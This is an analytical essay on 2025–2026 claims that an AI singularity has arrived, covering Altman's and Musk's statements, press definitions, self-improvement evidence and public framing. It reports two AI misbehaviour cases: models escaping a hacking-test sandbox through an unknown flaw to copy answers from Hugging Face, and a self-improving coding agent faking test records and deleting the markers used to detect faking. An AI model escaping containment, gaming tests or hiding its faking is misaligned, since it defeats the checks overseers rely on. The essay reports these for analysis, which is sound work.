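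Many people shortened their forecasts that month. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a Defense One story published on 19 November and headlined "I was seriously wrong" (Croxton, 2026), experts said that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year. Such admissions are evidence that the pace surprised informed people, but they don't make the new dates reliable. Less than twelve months earlier, *AI 2027* had moved its forecast about three years in the opposite direction. When many experts change their minds because of the same report, and can't see most of its evidence, their agreement supports the new dates less than it seems to.

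### The claim that nobody has observed an acceleration

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, claims that the record contains "exactly zero instances" of the explosion Good described, and that AI progress shows no inflection point. Later evidence has affected these two claims differently.

The claim about the inflection point was doubtful when the article appeared. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months in METR's original trend. Epoch AI's capability index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024 as it had before. AI was doing little AI research at that time, so this acceleration is not evidence of a self-improvement loop. It shows that progress can speed up for other reasons, which is another reason a takeoff would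 be hard to recognise from its speed.

Mohamed El Louadi, who wrote the article, missed this partly because of how he made his graph. He used a known formula to calculate, from the growth in computing power, the error a model should make in predicting text. Better algorithms, whether invented by people or AI, cannot bend a line calculated this way. His other graph compares rising research spending with yearly gains on a test of general knowledge, which shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The test is marked out of 100, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the top.

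METR's findings have since weakened the claim further, because they point to an acceleration probably driven mainly by AI. But El Louadi's stricter claim, that no system has shown sustained self-improvement without people, still fits the public evidence. According to EconoTimes, METR found that AI had not yet done major, high-impact model-training tasks on its own, though Brinsa reports that staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of training.

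## Company leaders and the press announce a singularity, 2025–2026

For decades, most writers used "singularity" to mean a future event. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the idea's vocabulary to describe the present. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his personal blog. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that the singularity itself had arrived, but in December 2026 he said that it was about to arrive.

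### The gentle singularity

Altman opened his essay by saying the takeoff had already started, but the rest was more cautious. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and accepted that this was not the same as a system updating its own code without people. He treated most of the other feedback loops that would drive a takeoff as hypothetical. If AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. It would also be different if people built the first million humanoid robots and those robots could then mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots and chip plants. Besides AI-assisted research, the only loop he described as already running was economic, with the value AI creates drawing investment into more data centres.

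In his Fortune column *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. He placed Altman among those who expect a slow takeoff, "or at least, slowish".

The essay's title comes from its claim that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Altman wrote that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth exponential. That describes exponential growth fairly, but it is equally true in every year, so it gives no reason to place an event horizon, or the start of a takeoff, in 2025. Kevin Kelly had made the same objection to Kurzweil. Altman in effect accepted Kelly's description of the curve but still treated one date as special.

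Altman's essay contains little of Vinge's argument. Vinge thought that nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman minds, while Altman forecast systems that find new insights in 2026, robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that only the discoveries themselves were hard to imagine. His view is also hard to reconcile with von Neumann's remark that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

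The remaining idea is mostly Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which smooth acceleration leads to superintelligence and people slowly merge with machines. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, observed that even Altman's title suggests a change that is "big but manageable and even mundane".

Altman's forecast for 2026 was right. *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by early December, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found mathematical weaknesses in existing cryptography. Altman deserves some credit, but he made the forecast after the horizon had supposedly been crossed. Its accuracy is therefore also a small piece of evidence that nobody had crossed one, at least in Vinge's sense of a point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

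### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman made the stronger claim on the podcast Relentless, released on 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding, "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in another Fortune article, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that Altman was thinking about what would come next for the first time in more than a decade. He expected the singularity to be "hugely positive". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss such a moment over lunch, though not very seriously. He also called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

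A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* dates the breach to 11 July and summarises OpenAI's account of it. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the closed test environment, reached the internet, and copied the test's solutions from a Hugging Face database. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face who was responsible.

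Fortune and ABC News both connected the breach with Altman's claim, but none of the remarks they quoted mentions the breach. He may have recorded the podcast before the disclosure.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a test environment would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself going, which "didn't happen at all", and OpenAI was still able to shut the models down. The breach is good evidence that the models were skilled hackers and that OpenAI had contained them badly. But a system can escape from a badly built test environment without improving itself or making the future harder to predict, so the breach is weak evidence for a singularity in any of the usual senses.

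A month later Altman sounded less sure that everything was changing at once. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview from 23 August, reports that he had expected GPT-4 to shake up the software industry quickly in 2023, and now thought he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. As an example, he said that he had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but still opened his emails and copied and pasted text as he had for twenty years. Such slow adoption is compatible with a gentle singularity, but it makes the claim that "this is the moment" harder to understand.

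### Musk's announcements

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had been making such claims for longer. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a January 2026 post by Musk, a similar one from the year before, and remarks going back to 2017. In July 2026 Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including the Hugging Face breach.

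Musk returned to the subject twice on 22 November, according to a Ticker News item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on an internet forum as *Welcome to the Singularity*. In one post, he said version 15 of Tesla's driving software was 25 times safer and concluded, "Welcome to the singularity". In the other, he told the science communicator Liv Boeree that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

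The first post uses the word very loosely. Even if the figure is right, it describes a large gain in one skill, while Good's machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity. The second is easier to check than anything Altman said, because "superintelligence" has published definitions. No publicly known system meets Bostrom's, which requires a system to surpass people in practically every field, so on the public evidence Musk's claim is false.

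Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He told the audience at a Google conference in May 2026 that they were standing in the "foothills of the singularity", which puts the singularity itself in the future. Marcus considered this the safer claim. But Tom's Hardware noted that neither Hassabis nor Altman had named a threshold for the singularity. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up".

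### What the press took the word to mean

Altman did not define the singularity, so reporters had to. The table adds two general news magazines to the outlets above. The Week published *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in the weeks after the podcast, and Newsweek published *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) in December.

| Article | What "singularity" means in it | Closest of the three senses |
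|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | AI surpasses humans | None at first; event horizon later in the article |
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, and the rapid progress may be hard to control | Intelligence explosion |
| Tom's Hardware | Machines design ever better successors and outstrip human intelligence | Intelligence explosion |
| The Week | People can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself | Intelligence explosion, with some event horizon |
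| Sanders, Newsweek | AI advances so rapidly that it escapes human control and comprehension | Event horizon |

None of the five used "singularity" to mean accelerating change, the sense that best fits Altman's essay. ABC News strayed furthest from that sense, reporting that Altman claimed AI had reached a threshold at which it "can improve itself". It quoted no remark in which he said this, and his essay had described self-improvement as larval. Many readers therefore judged a claim that Altman may not have meant to make.

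Fortune also misdescribed Kurzweil's view. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted the gradual change Altman describes with Kurzweil's "unmistakable break", after which nobody can predict technological progress. Such a break is closer to Vinge's view, since Kurzweil and Altman describe much the same smooth curve.

Tom's Hardware tried to test the claim with OpenAI's accounts. It argued that in an intelligence explosion, the capability a company gets from each unit of computing should climb steeply, but OpenAI's cost of running its models had risen fourfold in 2025 and its gross margin had fallen from 40 to 33 per cent. These figures don't show that capability per unit of computing failed to climb steeply. The fourfold rise is in the total bill, which also grows when more people use the models. The lower margin means that OpenAI spent 67 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue, up from 60,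 an increase of about 12 per cent. If a dollar bought customers a model more than 12 per cent better than the year before, the cost per unit of capability fell.

### Whether current models improve themselves

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave the most detailed reply to Altman within a week. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), they attribute to Vinge a "precise meaning" of the term: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's systems do neither.

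A language model's billions of internal settings, or weights, are fixed before anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a smarter model, a company has to do another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter concede that models help with this by generating training data, tuning prompts and writing the software around the model. But people start every round of this work, and the model never changes its own weights as it runs.

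They are right about the weights, but Good's argument requires a machine only to design a better one, not to change itself. A model with frozen weights could do all the research for its successor. Frozen weights do affect the speed of improvement, however. If the main improvements arrive only with a new training run, each cycle takes months, and Ord's work on generation times explains why that matters.

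In 2025 Kahn described an experiment in which a system improved itself without changing its weights. Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI and the computer scientist Jeff Clune built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that reads the logs of its performance on a test, proposes one change to its own code, makes the change and takes the test again. It keeps every version that works, including the worse ones, so that it can return to an earlier version and try a different change. After 80 generations its score on one coding test had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On another it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the best agent written by people.

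This is literally recursive self-improvement, and some of the gains remained when the researchers swapped in a different language model. But the system rewrote only the software around the model, which Riemer and Peter had allowed for. It also sometimes faked the records of its tests. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the faking.

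AI now helps the companies build its successor models. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to automate AI research, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and attributes much of the increase to AI. So the claim that AI "cannot make itself smarter" is too simple for late 2026. Riemer and Peter's conclusion that no runaway loop exists still fits the public evidence, but because AI does not yet do the major training work alone, not because its weights are frozen.

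Their test of who starts the loop will become less useful as automation advances, because a person could press a button and AI could then do every step of designing, training and checking the next model. The loop would still be "human-initiated" but very close to what Good described.

Riemer and Peter also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent, because there is no "single ladder" that both are climbing. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do. This is a good objection to a single score for intelligence, but people and machines can still be compared field by field, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires. Marcus made a similar comparison using ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counted at most two that AI could do. He was judging his own bet, but anyone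 can repeat the exercise with newer systems.

### Whether a gradual change deserves the name

The technology executive Robert Szczerba said in Forbes, as quoted by The Week, that Altman may be right that a "gentler singularity is already underway", in which AI steadily reshapes work and research. But he saw no evidence of a runaway cycle or a point of no return.

Bostrom offered a better reason to take a quiet singularity seriously. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller can cross the event horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever while everything "still seems the same as before". If the comparison holds, the ordinariness of daily life in 2026 is evidence neither for nor against Altman's claim. In general relativity, the position of an event horizon depends on the black hole's whole future, so no traveller can find it by measuring the surroundings.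 Likewise, the claim that humanity has passed a point of no return means that no later law, war or agreement could turn it back, and nobody can observe that. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and compared working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

A smooth, gradual process could still reasonably be called a singularity if it ended in a world that people at its beginning could not have predicted or understood. A hyperbola is smooth at every point before it reaches infinity, and historians speak of an Industrial Revolution that took generations. Whether the name fits would then depend on how the process ends, which Altman could not tell from what he could see in July. If AI progress levelled off in 2028, historians would probably remember 2026 as a remarkable year for software and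 mathematics, but if it continued to superintelligence, they might date the singularity from 2026 or earlier.

### Whether the claim could be shown false

By December Altman himself was again describing the singularity as still to come. On a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders reports that Altman wanted governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people, so that people can "still understand and make good predictions about the future". He was not very confident that anyone could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong.

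This is much closer to Vinge than the 2025 essay was. The danger now is that people lose the ability to predict once machines become much smarter than they are. A limit also makes sense only if people can still turn back, which is hard to reconcile with having passed an event horizon eighteen months earlier. If the singularity was still to come in December, it had not arrived in July, unless the meaning of the word had changed in between. The meaning may have changed within a single conversation, since in the edited transcript on 凤凰网 Altman also asks how people should get through the age of the singularity, as if it had begun.

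Altman's July claim could not be shown false, because he did not say what would count against it. A system that escaped control would seem to confirm it, and so would ordinary working life, since a gentle singularity is supposed to feel normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that on Altman's view each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Marcus checked the claim against several definitions, including Good's, Kurzweil's merger of people with machines, and growth beyond human control. He rejected it under every one, though Altman could answer that he had not adopted any of them.

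The claim can be tested once its meaning is specified. If it means that an intelligence explosion is under way, researchers can measure whether each generation of AI speeds up the next enough to keep the process going. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the speed-up was not yet large enough. Altman's essay provides a possible threshold, a decade's worth of research in a year. That would be a tenfold speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of about twofold at one company. If the claim means that the future has become unpredictable, forecasters can check whether their one-year predictions have become less accurate.

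If the claim of a singularity means only that technological progress is accelerating, it is probably true. But progress in AI had already sped up in 2024, and according to Kurzweil, technology has been accelerating for as long as there have been people, so acceleration alone is no reason to call July 2026 "the moment".

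## What the singularity framing does to public debate

Talk of a singularity may change what people do about AI even if no singularity ever happens. Framing means presenting a subject so that some features stand out and a certain judgement seems natural. Critics say that the singularity framing makes a choice look inevitable and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Researchers have tested the second claim in experiments, while the evidence for the first is mostly historical.

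### Inevitability

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the sense that the singularity is inevitable back to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a general law that technology accelerates. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to rise almost vertically by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that a singularity would come than of how it would happen, and in 1993 he argued that competition would make it unstoppable. Kurzweil went furthest and called the singularity humanity's "destiny".

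Fisher and Severini call people who are certain that AI will transform society "strong transformationalists", and people who think it only likely "weak" ones. They suspect that weak transformationalists borrow more from strong ones than they admit. In his 2014 book, for example, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. But only 31 per cent of the people invited had replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend such conferences probably take the idea seriously already. This is a good reason to distrust the dates the surveys produced, though it does not show how wrong they were.

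Fisher and Severini are almost as hard on the singularity's sceptics as on its proponents. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent. Fisher and Severini think that both sides are really arguing about how history works, and that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle that.

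Critics of the singularity framing worry mainly that a belief in inevitability can bring about what it predicts. Suppose two companies would both rather not build a dangerous machine. If each is convinced that the other will build it anyway, each expects that holding back would lose it the market and prevent nothing, so both go ahead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) illustrates self-fulfilling beliefs with a bank run, in which depositors who think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. The comparison with AI is only partly right. A rumour can ruin a sound bank, but belief can affect only who builds a superintelligence and how soon, not whether it is possible to build one.

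In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that Noema published in December 2025, O'Sullivan focuses on who gains from the singularity framing. He describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability", in which investors put in money because human-level AI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research are left short of money, so fewer alternatives to the predicted future are developed. Meanwhile, the companies that warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to prevent it.

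O'Sullivan's best example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission "was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The episode shows that the board could not overrule the company's staff and its main investor. It is much weaker evidence about whether people at OpenAI believed their own forecasts, and it has no bearing on whether they were true.

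O'Sullivan also argues that forecasters keep predicting human-level AI in five to twenty years because that is near enough to justify huge investment and far enough off to postpone accountability. This argument fits much of the field's history better than it fits 2026, when some company leaders say superintelligence is already here and others expect it within a year or two. A prediction for next year also attracts investment, but people will soon be able to check it.

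The most important reply is that many people who use the framing want to stop what it describes. Good's argument was conditional on somebody building the first machine, and Chalmers explicitly allowed that governments might prevent it. Bill Joy read Kurzweil and concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous work. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional, and they want an international ban on building it. In December 2026, even Altman was asking governments to limit how intelligent models may become. O'Sullivan suggests international limits on the most dangerous AI research, so he is closer to some of the people he criticises than his essay implies.

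The charge of fatalism therefore applies to Vinge and Kurzweil, who added the claim that nobody could or would stop the process, but not to the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. O'Sullivan can still answer that a warning may work as an advertisement, because a company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. One way to tell whether a company's warning is sincere is to see whether the company supports binding limits that would cost it money.

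### Distraction

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms became common in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. That June, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, appealed to the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This rule rebuts the suggestion that speculative risks deserve no attention, but it provides no method for dividing limited attention between a speculative risk and a certain one.

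O'Sullivan gives examples of problems he thinks people neglect. Handheld devices direct warehouse workers' movements and monitor their breaks. Moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He argues that governments have focused on hypothetical future systems instead, and cites the American Executive Order 14110, which placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. But President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, nearly eleven months before the essay appeared, so the order can't explain why American regulators were neglecting warehouse workers at the end of that year.

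*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to groups that read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content more than in tone.

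Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised the capability rating for that risk by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from present harms, they should have lowered the ratings for those harms.

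| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

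A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction from distraction, though only the first is statistically significant. The only result that suggests distraction is a 0.42-point fall in the impact rating. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment.

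*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the study to argue that people should generally disbelieve claims that one worry about AI crowds out another. The first row of the table gives some support to the idea that worries are complements, since reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. The other rows mostly show no detectable effect, which counts against distraction but does not establish that the worries reinforce each other. Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

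The experiments barely test the political version of the claim. A participant can rate two dangers highly, but a parliament with one week for AI legislation has to choose between them, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The study measured what people thought after five headlines, while critics such as O'Sullivan are concerned with years of repetition and with what governments and funders do. It also did not compare a sudden catastrophe with a gradual one, so it gives no direct evidence about the singularity framing.

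Talk of extinction may instead have too little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the story concerns them personally. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want to limit superintelligence may do better to focus on these topics and rarely mention superintelligence itself.

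### What the news reports

Studies of news coverage, at least up to 2024, do not support O'Sullivan's claim that hypothetical catastrophe has become the centre of public discourse. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 outlets in 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that reported a harm or risk and sort the results into categories.

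Of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, 7.24 per cent (about 1,180) mentioned existential risks. That is just under 3 per cent of all the articles about AI in the sample. Societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent of the harm articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent, and environmental damage in only 1.86 per cent, so people who worry about AI's energy use had more reason to complain of neglect. The share of harm articles mentioning existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 per cent, and was higher in right-leaning outlets than in left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent).

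These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 1,060 examples they had sorted by hand and found that it had put 14.6 per cent in a clearly wrong category. They could not collect most articles behind paywalls. Their existential category covers more than superintelligence, since it includes a loss of control that leads to cyber conflict or nuclear war. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing remark.

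Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used broader categories to classify articles from six countries and found safety problems in 20 per cent of the American articles that reported harm. But that category combines ordinary failures with catastrophe. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about flaws such as guardrails that are easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about machines that might annihilate humankind. Quoting the 20 per cent as the share of articles about catastrophe would therefore greatly overstate it.

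*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that warnings took up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release, and that more articles mentioned "AI risks" without saying which. Readers could take the phrase to mean anything from a biased hiring program to the end of the world.

Tone also depends on where a newspaper is published. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman allowed for how negative each article was in general. North American newspapers were less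 negative about AI than about other subjects: the model classed 33 per cent of their articles about AI as negative, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Much of the apparent fear of AI therefore reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. A study summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found hardly any mention of risk in Chinese state-aligned media.

None of these studies examines discussion of the singularity separately. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) comes closest. It looks at which words occur in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. "Singularity" appears in only one of the topics it lists, a Twitter topic on existential risk that also includes "take over", "destroy", "utopia" and "wipe out". This suggests that the word was used more on social media than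 in newspapers, and more for extreme outcomes, good and bad, than for a rate of progress. But the data in all these studies end by October 2024, well before Altman and Musk announced that the singularity had arrived, and its share of the discussion may have risen since.

### What the public wants

Polls show wide support for slower AI development but reveal little about the reasons for it. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Asking people to choose between safety and speed is more informative than asking whether they favour safety, but the question did not specify how much slower development would be or what people would have to give up.

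In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, and 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The majority is larger because it combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow development, and few people would say they wanted an unsafe machine. The two groups would also disagree once a company claimed to have proved its system safe.

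Opposition to superhuman AI is older than these polls. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 63 per cent of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. The survey asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and although some questions also came in a reversed form, the researchers did not vary the wording systematically. The results are therefore better for tracking opinion over time than for measuring the exact size of a majority.

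None of these questions is about whether people expect a sudden change, so the answers cannot show that the singularity framing produced them. Someone may want slower AI development because they worry about their job. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants thought present harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, and rated the two about equal in impact if they occurred. People could support a ban even if they think a catastrophe is improbable, because they do not want to risk it.

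### Preparing for a jump or for a slope

A sudden takeoff would call for different policies from a gradual one. If a takeoff lasts weeks, governments cannot learn from their mistakes during it, so any safeguards, treaties and means of shutting systems down have to exist beforehand. If it lasts many years, governments can watch what weaker systems do, fix problems as they appear and help people to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, favour the second approach. Each approach has drawbacks if the takeoff happens at the other speed.

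| Policy | If takeoff lasts weeks | If takeoff lasts a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare in advance | Safeguards may be ready, provided that somebody foresaw the right danger | Early rules may block useful work and go out of date |
| Monitor and adapt | Evidence arrives too late to use | Governments can correct mistakes while systems are still weak |

How well monitoring works depends on how long a government takes to respond. A government that needs three months to gather evidence and nine to pass a rule could do this ten times in a ten-year takeoff and three times in a three-year one, but it would not finish once in a six-month takeoff. It could save most of that time by passing the rule in advance, to take effect when a measurement reaches a set level. The measurement has to be something people can check, such as the speed of progress on a fixed set of tasks. "The singularity" would not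 work as the trigger, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it has arrived.

Gradual change can also be dangerous. Jedlička examines two accounts of slow catastrophe from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms that build up until society collapses, and compares this to the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly coming to the boil. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles in each. In both accounts, no single event is alarming enough to make anyone act, so a policy of waiting for a dramatic warning would fail, as would one that prepared only for a machine seizing power overnight.

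Jedlička objects that people, unlike frogs, notice what is happening to them and organise. Textile workers broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Such resistance could slow or redirect a gradual change, but it may not be strong enough, since Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived.

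Jedlička also thinks that the most serious disruption could come before any technical threshold, because people expect one. He calls this a "social singularity". If millions of workers believed that machines would replace them within a year, they might strike or stop training for their professions, whether or not the machines were coming. He supports the idea with historical comparisons but does not measure how strong such reactions would be. Even so, the idea gives officials and company leaders a reason to be careful about announcing a singularity.

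Some researchers think that the image of a sudden break makes people overlook change that is continuous but very fast. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, for instance, the world economy would double in four years, faster than it ever has. Because the change would not happen on any single day, someone waiting for a sudden break might conclude that the forecasters had been wrong.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth makes this worse. Suppose that some ability of AI systems doubles every four months, rising from 1 to 8 in the first year. A person who expects the same gain in the second year will predict 15, but the actual figure will be 64. There was no sudden leap, since every doubling took four months, but a plan made for 15 will probably fail.

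Calling a change "gradual" can mislead people in the same way, because the word sounds slow. Altman's "gentle singularity" may reassure readers about a process that he expects to bring superintelligence. Most of the experts whom reporters asked about his July announcement rejected it, with good reason. But a reader could easily take their answer to mean that nothing unusual was happening, even though METR later estimated that one leading company's progress had roughly doubled in speed that year.
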